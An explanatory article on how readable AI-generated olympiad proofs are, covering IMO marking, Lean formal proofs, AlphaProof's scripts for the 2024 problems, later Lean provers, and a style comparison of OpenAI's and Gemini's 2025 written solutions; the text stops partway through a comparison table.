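# Readability and style of AI-generated olympiad proofs

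## Olympiad proofs, proof assistants and what "readable" can mean

An AI-generated olympiad proof is a computer system's written solution to a problem from a mathematics contest for school students. AI developers most often use the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959 and sets six problems a year. Between 2024 and 2026, the best systems went from solving four of the six to solving all of them. Some of their proofs are pages of computer code, some are terse notes in incomplete sentences, and some read like a textbook.

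### How the IMO marks a solution

Countries send teams of up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days, using pen, ruler and compasses but no calculator. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging). Many ask for an answer, such as all whole numbers with a certain property, but finding it is usually the smaller part of the work. The contestant also has to prove that every number in the answer has the property and that no other number does.

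Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each problem earns a whole number of points up to seven, and a perfect paper scores 42. Before the contest, the Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, each team's leader and deputy assess their own students' scripts, and coordinators provided by the host assess them independently. Two coordinators then meet the leader to try to agree on a mark. If they can't agree, the decision goes to the official in charge of that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and as a last resort to the Jury.

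An incomplete solution can still earn some of a problem's seven points. One contestant in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) scored 7, 7, 4, 7, 7 and 7, and the three lost points put them in ninth place with a total of 39.

The IMO rules don't provide marks for style. Leaders must see that contestants' scores "fairly reward the quality of their work", but the same clause ties those scores to the marking scheme, and a clumsy solution that is complete and correct earns the same seven points as an elegant one. Clear writing helps a contestant only indirectly, because a coordinator who cannot follow a step may doubt that it is there. Even this effect is limited, because contestants write in their own languages and the leader is in the room to explain the script. The rules allow for taste only in a clause that lets the Jury give a special prize, separate from the score, for a solution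 it considers outstanding.

A mark of 7 out of 7 is good evidence that a machine proof is complete and correct, but it is hardly evidence of what the proof is like to read.

### Informal and formal proofs

What contestants write are informal proofs, in ordinary mathematical language, for a person to check. Here is one, for the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2(m + n), which is even.

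The writer trusts the reader to fill small gaps, such as the rule of algebra that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). How large a gap is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and readers can disagree.

A formal proof leaves no such judgement to the reader. Its author writes it in a computer language, and a program checks every step. The language that matters most for olympiad problems is Lean, a proof assistant, which means a programming language and a checker in one. The same theorem in Lean looks like this:

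```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  omega
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if integers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The labels `ha` and `hb` refer to the assumptions that a and b are even. The definition of `Even` comes from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which people have mostly written by hand. In mathlib, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r.

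The word `by` opens the proof, and each line after it is a tactic, a command that transforms the current goal (what remains to be proved). The first `obtain` unpacks the assumption about a into a number m and the equation a = m + m. The second does the same for b, with a number n. Then `use m + n` supplies m + n as the number whose double is a + b, which leaves the goal a + b = (m + n) + (m + n). The last tactic, `omega`, proves that goal with an automatic procedure for simple integer arithmetic. The proof text doesn't explain why the equation holds beyond naming `omega`. That hardly matters here, but in a longer proof one such command can stand in for a large search.

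In the background, the tactics assemble a complete proof in which every logical step is explicit. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then accepts or rejects that proof. A faulty tactic cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks the proof itself, regardless of how the tactics found it.

The software firm noze writes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that a Lean certificate moves trust from the AI model to the kernel, but a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. If someone had typed `Even (a * b)` in the example by mistake, Lean would still accept a valid proof of it, though it would be the wrong theorem.

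A newcomer's question in the Lean community's chat archive (2025) describes how contest problems are given to a prover. The word `sorry` marks each gap in the code. The prover must fill these gaps without changing the rest of the code, and the problem counts as solved once Lean confirms that every expression is correct.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

The first medal-level result came through formal proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, including the hardest of that year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, in geometry. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People translated the problems into formal language, and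 some solutions took up to three days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules.

A year later the leading entries were in English. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported 35 points for a Google model that worked from the official problem texts within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model (Dawn, 2025). In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Publicly available models were far behind. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests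 before the problems can enter their training data, found that they scored below 40% on the same six problems.

In 2026, the Chinese companies Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) and Huawei each scored a perfect 42 at the IMO, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. AI companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that human help was banned during the test and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Richard Chen (2026) noted in the *South China Morning Post* article *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of its family and still in beta. Seven of the 666 students in Shanghai also got full marks.

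Systems outside the official assessment did equally well. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four of them, and GMA News reported that each scored 42. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up whose AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, without tools, and its procedure shows how developers now mark proofs in bulk. The model wrote four solutions to each problem. Another model drafted a marking rubric for each problem, which the company checked against published solutions. Three models then judged every solution separately, and a solution passed only if all three agreed. All 24 passed. Human experts marked only six of the 24, one per problem, which the company had picked in advance, and gave each of them 7.

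Full marks have therefore come from both lightweight and large models, and from companies in two countries. Correctness no longer separates the best systems at this level. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), Beckett Bradford, a high-school student in New York, sees "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO", in the sense that a system can output a document that would score 7 on most or all of the problems. Bradford finds that the solutions still vary widely. Many take unexpected and sometimes circuitous routes, and a few are very good. Bradford once composed a problem and solved it in about forty minutes; GPT-6 took about three minutes and found a much cleaner argument.

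### Three meanings of "readable"

The word "readable" can refer to at least three different properties of a proof. Legibility is how easily a reader can check each step. Explanatory value is how well the proof shows why its theorem is true. Surveyability is whether a person can take in and check the whole proof.

A small theorem is enough to distinguish them. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. The standard school proof uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1. Suppose it holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the formula also holds for n + 1, and therefore for every n.

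Each step there takes a moment to check, and the whole fits in a few lines, so the proof is legible and surveyable. Plenty of readers finish it none the wiser about why odd numbers should have anything to do with squares. (Philosophers disagree about whether a proof by induction can explain its theorem at all.)

A square of dots, n on each side, can be split into L-shaped layers around one corner. The corner dot is the first layer, the three dots around it are the second, and the five around those are the third. The theorem is true because the sizes of these layers are the odd numbers. But the sketch omits the argument that the kth layer always has 2k − 1 dots, which holds because each arm has k dots and the two arms share one. A reader who does not see this will be stuck, so the sketch is less legible than the induction, although it explains more.

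A computer could also verify the pattern for every n up to a million by printing one line for each. Line 2 is 1 + 3 = 4 = 2², line 3 is 4 + 5 = 9 = 3², and each later line adds the next odd number to the previous total. A child could check any of these lines, but checking them all at ten seconds a line would take almost four months without a break. The printout is very legible, but nobody could survey it or learn from it why the pattern holds.

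AxiomProver produced Lean proofs for all twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the proof for problem A1 has 652 lines, 23 theorems and 561 tactics, and the one for A3 has 1,333 lines, 78 theorems and 1,701 tactics. Someone fluent in Lean can work out what a given tactic does, but following the whole A3 proof also requires keeping track of 78 theorems.

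A formal proof can be long even when the mathematics is easy. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes a Putnam problem whose informal proof was obvious but whose Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines, and concludes that "informal clarity and formal verbosity can be very far apart". The kernel checks every line regardless of the proof's length, so a formal proof can grow to a length that no marker would accept in an informal one.

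Legibility also depends on who is reading. Evan Chen, who writes solutions to each year's problems for students in training, warns in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) that his versions are "a bit more advanced and terse" than the organisers' official ones. His geometry solutions use directed angles without comment. This convention lets the writer avoid treating each arrangement of the points separately. A seasoned contestant reads such a solution faster than the official one, but a beginner may get stuck early on. Terse olympiad proofs were common long before machines wrote any, and a complaint that a machine's proof is hard to follow means little unless the reader's experience is known.

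A proof can lack explanatory value even for an expert who checks every step. AlphaProof's solution to one of the hard problems of 2024 earned all seven points, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* says it "wasn't very insightful".

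## AlphaProof's Lean scripts for the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof's solutions to Problems 1, 2 and 6 of the 2024 olympiad are Lean scripts. Problem 6 was the hardest that year, and its script is the one that Epoch AI found uninsightful. The mathematics needs little beyond school algebra, so a reader can compare the script with a human proof and see where they differ.

### What Problem 6 asks for

The problem concerns functions f that turn each rational number into a rational number. Such a function is "aquaesulian" (after Aquae Sulis, the Roman name for Bath, where the contest took place) if at least one of these equations holds for every pair of rationals x and y:

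> First equation: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
>
> Second equation: f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

For each pair of rational numbers, an aquaesulian function satisfies at least one of two equations, and which one holds may change from pair to pair. The contestant must find the smallest c such that no aquaesulian function gives more than c different values of f(r) + f(−r). The answer is 2.

In Lean, the goal has the form `IsLeast {...} 2`, where the set in braces contains every integer c that works as a bound. Proving it requires showing that 2 is a valid bound for every aquaesulian function and that no smaller bound works, which takes one function with two different sums. The formal statement also requires the set of sums to be `Finite`, because mathlib's counting function `ncard` returns 0 for an infinite set. Without this requirement, a function with infinitely many sums would count as having at most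 two.

No person gave AlphaProof the answer 2. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the blog Lemmata, Google's language model Gemini generated many candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains the objection that AlphaProof was given the answer, although finding it is part of the problem.

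The human-written formal proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6* uses f(x) = ⌊x⌋ − {x} as its example of a function with two sums, where ⌊x⌋ is the largest whole number not above x and {x} is the fraction left over. For example, f(2.3) = 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, and f(m + s) = m − s for any whole number m and any s with 0 ≤ s < 1.

It takes a few lines to check by hand that this f is aquaesulian. Write x = m + s and y = n + t in the same way. Then x + f(y) = m + n + (s − t). If s is at least t, its fractional part is s − t, so f(x + f(y)) = m + n − (s − t). This equals (m − s) + (n + t) = f(x) + y, so the first equation holds. If s is less than t, the same calculation with f(x) + y = m + n + (t − s) gives the second equation.

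For a whole number r, f(r) = r and f(−r) = −r, so f(r) + f(−r) = 0. For r = 1/2, f(1/2) = −1/2. Since −1/2 = −1 + 1/2, f(−1/2) = −1 − 1/2 = −3/2, and the sum is −2. The sum takes two different values for this function, so no bound below 2 can work.

### Two routes to the bound

The harder half of the proof is showing that no aquaesulian function f gives three different values of f(r) + f(−r). A human solver proves a series of facts about f, each of which makes the next easier to prove.

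Setting y = x turns both equations into f(x + f(x)) = f(x) + x. Suppose f(a) = f(b). With x = a and y = b, the first equation reads f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Its left side equals f(a + f(a)) = f(a) + a, so a = b. The second equation leads to the same conclusion, so f never takes the same value twice. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) turns the first equation into f(x + f(−f(x))) = 0 and the second into 0 = x + f(−f(x)). Since f maps only 0 to 0, f(−f(x)) = −x in either case.

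The Lean community file, which follows one of the official solutions, keeps these facts as separate theorems with names such as `apply_zero` and `apply_neg_apply`. Its English introduction identifies the last fact, in the form f(−f(−x)) = x, as the key observation. A theorem near the end shows that, of any two different sums f(r) + f(−r), one must be 0. There can therefore be at most two different sums, since three would include two that are not 0. A reader can see how the proof is organised without reading the algebra in between.

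AlphaProof took a different approach. *AlphaProof and the IMO* tentatively concludes that its script "doesn't prove anything general about f". The script repeatedly applies the defining condition to particular numbers, each "or" creates more cases, and the script eventually resolves them all. The essay considers this a deeper problem than untidy code, because a mathematician would not want to work with the proof's structure even after cleanup. This assessment comes from reading the script alongside English comments, so it is not a reaction to unfamiliar notation.

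### Reading the code

The notation is a separate obstacle. Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, announced the scripts in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, and within about an hour experienced Lean users were analyzing them in detail.

One of them, the mathematician Floris van Doorn, picked out the expression `u<|@@↑(( (-a )))`, which means `u (-a)`, the value of the function u at −a. It evidently comes from Problem 6, the only one of the three about functions of rational numbers. The symbol `<|` applies the function on its left to whatever follows. The arrow normally converts a number from one type to another, but a is already rational, so the arrow has no effect here, and neither do the two `@` signs or the extra brackets.

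The script for Problem 2 opens more strangely, with an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`, before it introduces any variables. Lean's induction splits a goal into a base case at 0 and a step from each number to the next. Nothing in the goal mentions 12, so the base case is the original problem unchanged, and the step is to prove the problem assuming it is already true. AlphaProof proved the problem in the base case. A person would finish the step with `assumption`, which closes a goal that is already among the assumptions, but AlphaProof used `congr 26`, which breaks an equation into matching parts up to 26 levels deep.

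Despite this oddity, the proof is good. Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number g for every large enough n. The only such pair is (1, 1), and the key idea is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. This number shares no factor greater than 1 with a or b, so by Euler's theorem there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1. Then a(aⁿ⁻¹ + b) = aⁿ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is 0, so ab + 1 divides aⁿ⁻¹ + b. By symmetry it divides bⁿ⁻¹ + a, and therefore it divides g. Since g divides aⁿ + b, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, ab + 1 divides b + 1. Therefore a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1.

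*AlphaProof and the IMO* finds that the script more or less matches the nicest official solution, except for the order of the steps. AlphaProof first proved that *if* ab + 1 divides g, then a = b = 1, and only afterwards that ab + 1 does divide g. Lean's `suffices` tactic is for arguing in this direction, and Jireh Loreaux noticed how often the scripts used it. Kevin Lacker guessed that the search works back from the goal and leaves the steps in the order it found them, whereas a person might rearrange them for the reader. Tidying the code would help a great deal here, unlike in Problem 6.

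A third difficulty is that automatic tactics can hide the reason for a step. The clearest case is a script of only two tactics, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, print in the supplement to their paper in *Nature*. It solves Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad. Given real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to prove that

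> (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

The first tactic invokes a library theorem, `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted`. This is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, with weights. AlphaProof used a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as the weights, which gives

> aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

It would now be enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1, but this inequality is not in the script. The second and last tactic, `nlinarith`, multiplies known facts together in pairs and then searches for a combination of the results that proves the goal. The script doesn't show the combination it finds. The hints given to `nlinarith` include `pow_three (a-b)`, the identity (a − b)³ = (a − b)·((a − b)·(a − b)), which is true of any two numbers and so contains no information about this problem. The hint is probably there to introduce the square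 of a − b, because `nlinarith` automatically adds the fact that squares are never negative.

A person can give the reason in a paragraph. The four numbers sum to 1, so the cube of their sum is also 1. Expanding (a + b + c + d)³ gives the four cubes, three of each product such as a²b, and six of each product such as abc. Because d ≤ b, a²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) is at most a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d). The ordering of the numbers gives similar bounds for the terms with b², c² and d². The four bounds add up to every term of the cube except the products like abc, which are positive, so the left side is less than 1. The argument depends on the ordering a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, but a reader cannot tell this from the script.

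The supplement's longer scripts combine all these habits. They often use `and` as a variable name. In a solution to a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral, AlphaProof splits the proof into cases according to whether the set of real numbers is empty, and closes the impossible empty case with the single word `subsingleton`.

### The comments came from people

DeepMind's website showed the scripts in 2024 with explanatory comments in English. When a user of the chat asked whether the AI had written the comments, Wieser replied that Lean experts had added them "to aid in public understanding". One of those experts said that the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise". The *Nature* paper prints effectively the same code without the comments. Wieser (2025) explained in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* that the team removed them to make each proof fit on a page.

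A reader of the bare code can rely on the names of the tactics and, if they know the library, the names of its theorems. They can also open the script in an editor with Lean installed, where placing the cursor after a tactic displays the current goal and the hypotheses available for proving it. This information, which isn't available on a printed page, is more exact than any comment. A patient reader can use it to check nearly every line, but it doesn't show why a step was worth taking.

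Old Lean code can also fail to run. Timothy Chow pasted one of the supplement's proofs into Lean a few days after publication and got an error, because the tactic `field_simp` had changed since AlphaProof used it. Wieser pointed to the version of Lean that the proof needed. Lean code written by humans goes out of date as well, but readers can usually still follow it from the named lemmas and the structure.

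### Why the scripts look this way

AlphaProof treats a proof as a game against Lean. *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on a post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes each position as an unfinished proof and each move as a tactic. A neural network suggests tactics at each position, six at a time in the settings Hubert and colleagues list, and a tree search explores the more promising ones. Lean rejects illegal moves and confirms when a proof is complete. The network is then trained on the successful proofs, which makes it more likely to suggest similar tactics. This process did not involve the readers who later struggled with the scripts.

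Each tactic also carries a penalty. The proof-tree diagram in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, shows a reward of −1 for a move. This favors proofs with fewer tactics, but those are not necessarily easier to read, because a long tactic gets the same penalty as a short one. In the 2020 solution, the first tactic contains five smaller proofs, each a `by linarith` showing that some number is not negative. Putting those five facts on their own lines would raise the script from two moves to seven, so a layout that many readers would find easier would score worse.

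The same accounting helps explain the induction on 12. According to the notes in *AlphaProof Paper*, when a tactic splits a goal into several, the search passes back the value of the hardest part. The useless induction created one branch containing the whole problem and one trivial branch. Only the first would have counted, so the detour added a small penalty of about one move to a long proof. The search also did not have to find the proof with the smallest penalty. During the contest, Google DeepMind kept training the system on variations of each problem "until a full solution could be found".

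Joseph Myers, one of the two people who marked the scripts, suggested another explanation for the pointless steps. They might have given AlphaProof time to "think", since language models sometimes do better when they can produce filler text before an answer. This could explain clutter inside a single tactic, but it is less convincing for a whole wasted step if the network starts afresh from each new position, as public descriptions of the search suggest.

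Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof trained on human Lean code for only 500 steps, using about 300,000 examples from mathlib that each pair a position with the tactic a person used there. The main reinforcement learning ran for a million steps, and only 10% of its data came from those examples. As this training would suggest, the scripts use mathlib's theorems fluently but ignore its conventions on naming and layout. To the Lean kernel, a name like `and` is as valid as any other, and a lemma that would help a reader brings no reward unless it also shortens the search.

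### AlphaGeometry 2's solution to Problem 4

A different system solved the geometry problem from the same olympiad, and its solution is much closer to what a contestant would write. In triangle ABC, I is the centre of the inscribed circle, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Y is the point on line BC, other than B, from which a line parallel to AB touches the inscribed circle. X is the point on line BC, other than C, from which a line parallel to AC touches it. P is the second point where line AI meets the circle through A, B and C. The task is to prove that angles KIL and XPY add up to 180°.

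According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. This makes L useful because, as the midpoint of the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB, it is equally far from A, E and B. The new point also creates pairs of similar triangles, including ABE and YBI. A reader can check that pair with a sketch. BI bisects the angle at B, so the two triangles have the same angle there. YI bisects the angle between BC and the second tangent from Y. The two bisected angles add up to 180° because that tangent is parallel to AB, so their halves add up to 90°. The angle at I is therefore a right angle, like the one at E.

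AlphaGeometry 2 was not rewarded for readable proofs either. But it works in a small geometry language whose statements are about points, lines, circles and angles, so each deduction is one a contestant might make. In *Seed-Prover*, Chen, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a ByteDance engine of the same general design. It applies its rules until no new facts appear, then traces back and keeps only the facts that the conclusion depends on. This would remove an unnecessary step like the induction on 12.

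AlphaGeometry uses a narrower language than Lean, and its proofs carry a weaker guarantee. In the thread opened by Meiburg (2025) in *Harmonic*, Myers argued that AlphaGeometry's solution is, strictly speaking, informal because it takes some information about the arrangement of points from a diagram.

### Lean proofs after AlphaProof

At the 2025 olympiad, two systems that wrote Lean proofs, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, produced far longer texts. ByteDance Seed (2025) gave line counts for three of Seed-Prover's solutions, and in Meiburg's thread Justin Asher gave character counts for Aristotle's. AxiomMath lists figures for AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam.

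| System | Problem | Length of the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | IMO 2024, Problem 1 | 6,400 characters |
| Aristotle | IMO 2025, Problem 1 | 96,000 characters |
| Aristotle | IMO 2025, Problem 5 | 98,000 characters |
| Seed-Prover | IMO 2025, Problem 1 | 4,000 lines |
| Seed-Prover | IMO 2025, Problem 3 | 2,000 lines |
| Seed-Prover | IMO 2025, Problem 4 | 4,000 lines |
| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025, Problem B3 | 340 lines, 11 theorems |
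| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025, Problem B4 | 1,061 lines, 23 theorems |
| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025, Problem B5 | 1,495 lines, 66 theorems |
| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025, Problem B6 | 1,019 lines, 30 theorems |

The problems differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. For scale, the longest human-written olympiad solution that Asher found in Lean had 47,000 characters. Myers, who wrote it, pointed out that this comparison somewhat favors human authors. Reviewers had shortened his solution, and its generally useful lemmas had moved into mathlib, whereas an AI system puts everything it needs into its own file.

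Harmonic's proofs are longer than AlphaProof's, but Myers found them "a lot more readable". They often use `have`, which states an intermediate claim before proving it, so a reader can follow the claims and skip the proofs. They still contain lines that no person would type, such as one that repeats almost the same long expression six times to show that three numbers divide another.

Some of Harmonic's proofs also use `native_decide`, which shows even less of the reasoning than `nlinarith`. The tactic compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result without having the kernel check it. Meiburg reported that the solution to Problem 3 used it once, to confirm that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. Although that calculation is easy to check by hand, Myers held that any proof relying on the tactic needs a human reviewer and is therefore informal rather than formally verified.

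Seed-Prover's scripts are divided into lemmas because of how the model was trained. *Seed-Prover* describes a reward of 1 for a successful proof and 0 otherwise, with a penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas before the main theorem. This structure was meant to help the search, since the system can prove lemmas separately, store them, and combine those found in different attempts. On the hardest problems it builds up a pool of several thousand. The structure also helps readers, though that was not its purpose, because it splits the proof into pieces that each begin with a statement. The lemma names are less helpful. The paper's example uses `round1_h0` and `round1_h1`, so a reader has to look at each statement to learn what the lemma is for.

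AxiomProver's proofs are structured similarly. The four Putnam solutions in the table average from about 23 to about 46 lines per theorem, so a typical theorem is short enough to study in one sitting. By contrast, each of the six AlphaProof scripts in the *Nature* supplement is a single theorem with no separate lemmas. The newer proofs are easier to read piece by piece, but their length still makes them hard to take in as a whole.

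## OpenAI's and Gemini's written solutions of 2025 compared

OpenAI's experimental model and Google's Gemini Deep Think both wrote their 2025 olympiad solutions in English, and both solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed on Problem 6. Because they solved the same problems for the same marks, readers can compare the style of their solutions while the mathematics stays nearly the same.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) is a typeset 13-page document that gives each official problem statement, followed by a solution with headings and numbered steps. OpenAI posted its solutions as text files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, described their format as "not quite MathML embedded in Markdown" (MathML is a markup language for formulas, and Markdown is one for ordinary text). The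 forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* opens with the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who linked to the solutions with the warning "Apologies in advance for its … distinct style" and added that the model was very much experimental.

Both sets of solutions are final answers, not reasoning traces, which are the working text a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's are easy to mistake for traces, and Epoch AI remarked that one passage reads more like raw reasoning than finished output. But a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* pointed out that the public has seen only what the model submitted. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the model thinks for hours, so the working behind each proof was presumably much longer than the proof.

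### Problem 1: covering a triangle of dots

Choose a whole number n, at least 3, and mark every point (a, b) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with a + b at most n + 1. The points form a triangle with n dots along each side. For n = 4 it looks like this:

```
•
• •
• • •
• • • •
```

The task is to cover all the dots with n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any of the triangle's sides, which run parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis and the line x + y = 0. The contestant must find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n.

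The usual solution counts the dots on the edge of the triangle. There are 3n − 3 of them, because each side has n dots and each corner belongs to two sides. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge dots. In the picture, four such lines could cover at most eight of the nine edge dots. When n is greater than 3, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. Deleting that line and its dots leaves a triangle with n − 1 dots along each side, which the remaining n − 1 lines must cover. The number of sunny lines does not change, because the deleted line was not sunny. Repeating this step brings n down to 3.

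With n = 3 there are six dots. Three vertical lines cover them with no sunny line. Two vertical lines and a sunny line through the remaining dot, (3, 1), cover them with one. The lines y = x, 2x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 5 are all sunny and cover the six dots, two each.

Two sunny lines are impossible. The third line would be parallel to one of the sides. If it runs along that side, it leaves three dots, any two of which lie on a line parallel to a side. If it doesn't, it misses all three dots on that side. In both cases, each sunny line can cover at most one of the three dots, so two sunny lines can't cover them all. Adding side lines to the arrangements for n = 3 gives arrangements with 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines for every larger n.

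In *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, Chen (2025) counts the edges and then reduces the problem from n to 3 in one sentence. Epoch AI quotes that sentence as an example of how a person handles the step.

### Gemini's lemma

Gemini removes all the non-sunny lines at once. It calls these lines "shady" and says at the start that its plan is "reducing the problem to the specific case where n = k", where k is the number of sunny lines. This plan depends on its Structural Lemma, which gives the exact positions of the shady lines. If the arrangement has three vertical lines, for example, they must be x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3. The same pattern holds for horizontal lines, counting up from the bottom, and for diagonal lines, counting inwards from the sloping side.

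The proof is another count. Suppose n = 5 and two of the five lines are vertical. The column x = 1 has five dots and the column x = 2 has four. Each of the three other lines crosses a column only once, so they cover at most three dots in any column. Both columns therefore need their own vertical line. In general, the column x = a has n + 1 − a dots. Gemini writes N_V for the number of vertical lines. If x = a is not one of the lines, the n − N_V non-vertical lines have to cover the whole column, so n + 1 − a ≤ n − N_V, which means a ≥ N_V + 1. Each column from x = 1 to x = N_V therefore has its own vertical line.

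The shady lines remove layers from the three sides, leaving a triangle with k dots along each side, which the k sunny lines must cover by themselves. So the original question reduces to finding the values of k for which k sunny lines can cover this triangle.

For k = 2 there are three dots, and any two of them lie on a shady line, so two sunny lines can cover at most two dots. For k ≥ 3, Gemini uses the same edge count as the human solution, but only once. The k sunny lines cover at most 2k of the 3k − 3 edge dots, so k is at most 3.

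Gemini's lemma makes the impossibility of k = 2 almost immediate. One commenter in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a forum thread about the marking, called the corresponding step in the usual solution "a mess", but the argument given above for n = 3 is only a few sentences long, so the advantage is modest. The lemma has the further advantage of describing every possible arrangement, while the usual solution shows that some side line exists at each stage but doesn't list where the shady lines end up.

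Accounts of OpenAI's solution to this problem differ. The commenter who compared it with Gemini's called it "a very human answer" that took the approach most human solvers would, and a second commenter in the same thread accepted that description. Epoch AI calls it "logically similar" to Gemini's and reports that both models replaced Chen's sentence with paragraphs of algebra. These accounts may be compatible, because the commenters were comparing the proofs' overall approaches and Epoch AI was comparing how the models justified one step. A solution can delete side lines one at a time, as a person would, and still use coordinates to prove that the remaining dots form a smaller triangle. OpenAI's model probably took the usual approach and wrote it out in more algebra than Chen needed.

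Epoch AI suspects that the algebra makes up for a lack of spatial intuition. Some of Gemini's sentences fit this idea. For example, after sliding the uncovered dots back to the corner of the grid, Gemini adds, "Since translation preserves slopes, these k lines are distinct and sunny." Someone looking at a diagram probably wouldn't think to mention this. But some of the extra length is there because Gemini's paragraphs prove a stronger lemma than Chen's sentence does.

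Gemini's solution to Problem 1 is much longer than Chen's. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) measured Chen's solutions by counting the strings of characters between spaces, which treats a symbol like a word. By this count, Chen's solution to Problem 1 has 321, excluding the drawings, and Gemini's has about 1,200. The paper's own system, also built on language models, needed 1,105 for this problem, but on Problems 2, 4 and 5 it stayed within about 15% of Chen's length. A drawing helps a human writer most on Problem 1.

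### The same step in both styles

Problem 3 allows a closer comparison, because the two models made the same argument at one point and differ there only in how they wrote it. The problem concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers. Such a function is "bonza" if, for all positive whole numbers a and b,

> f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾.

The contestant must find the smallest c such that f(n) is at most cn for every bonza function f and every n. The answer is 4.

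The first stage of the proof shows that a bonza function either leaves every number unchanged or equals 1 at every odd prime. The next stage shows that in the second case every value of f is a power of 2. Suppose an odd prime r divided some value f(n). Since f(r) = 1, taking a = n and b = r in the condition shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r does too. But r also divides rⁿ, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.

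OpenAI's version, which Epoch AI reproduces, comes under the numbered heading "Structure in non-identity case". It opens by stating its aim: "First, show no odd prime can divide any value." After that, the model writes in fragments. It gives the substitution without a verb, as "modulus f(n) divisible by r", and the contradiction as "difference -1 mod r, impossible". It then writes "So cannot." and "So indeed:" before restating the result, which it labels (**) for later reference.

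Gemini writes "Let q be an odd prime factor of f(n)". It then derives a contradiction in short sentences that are grammatical when the symbols are read aloud, and ends with "Thus f(n) is a power of 2."

| Feature of the passage | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| English words, leaving out formulas | about 50 | about 30 |
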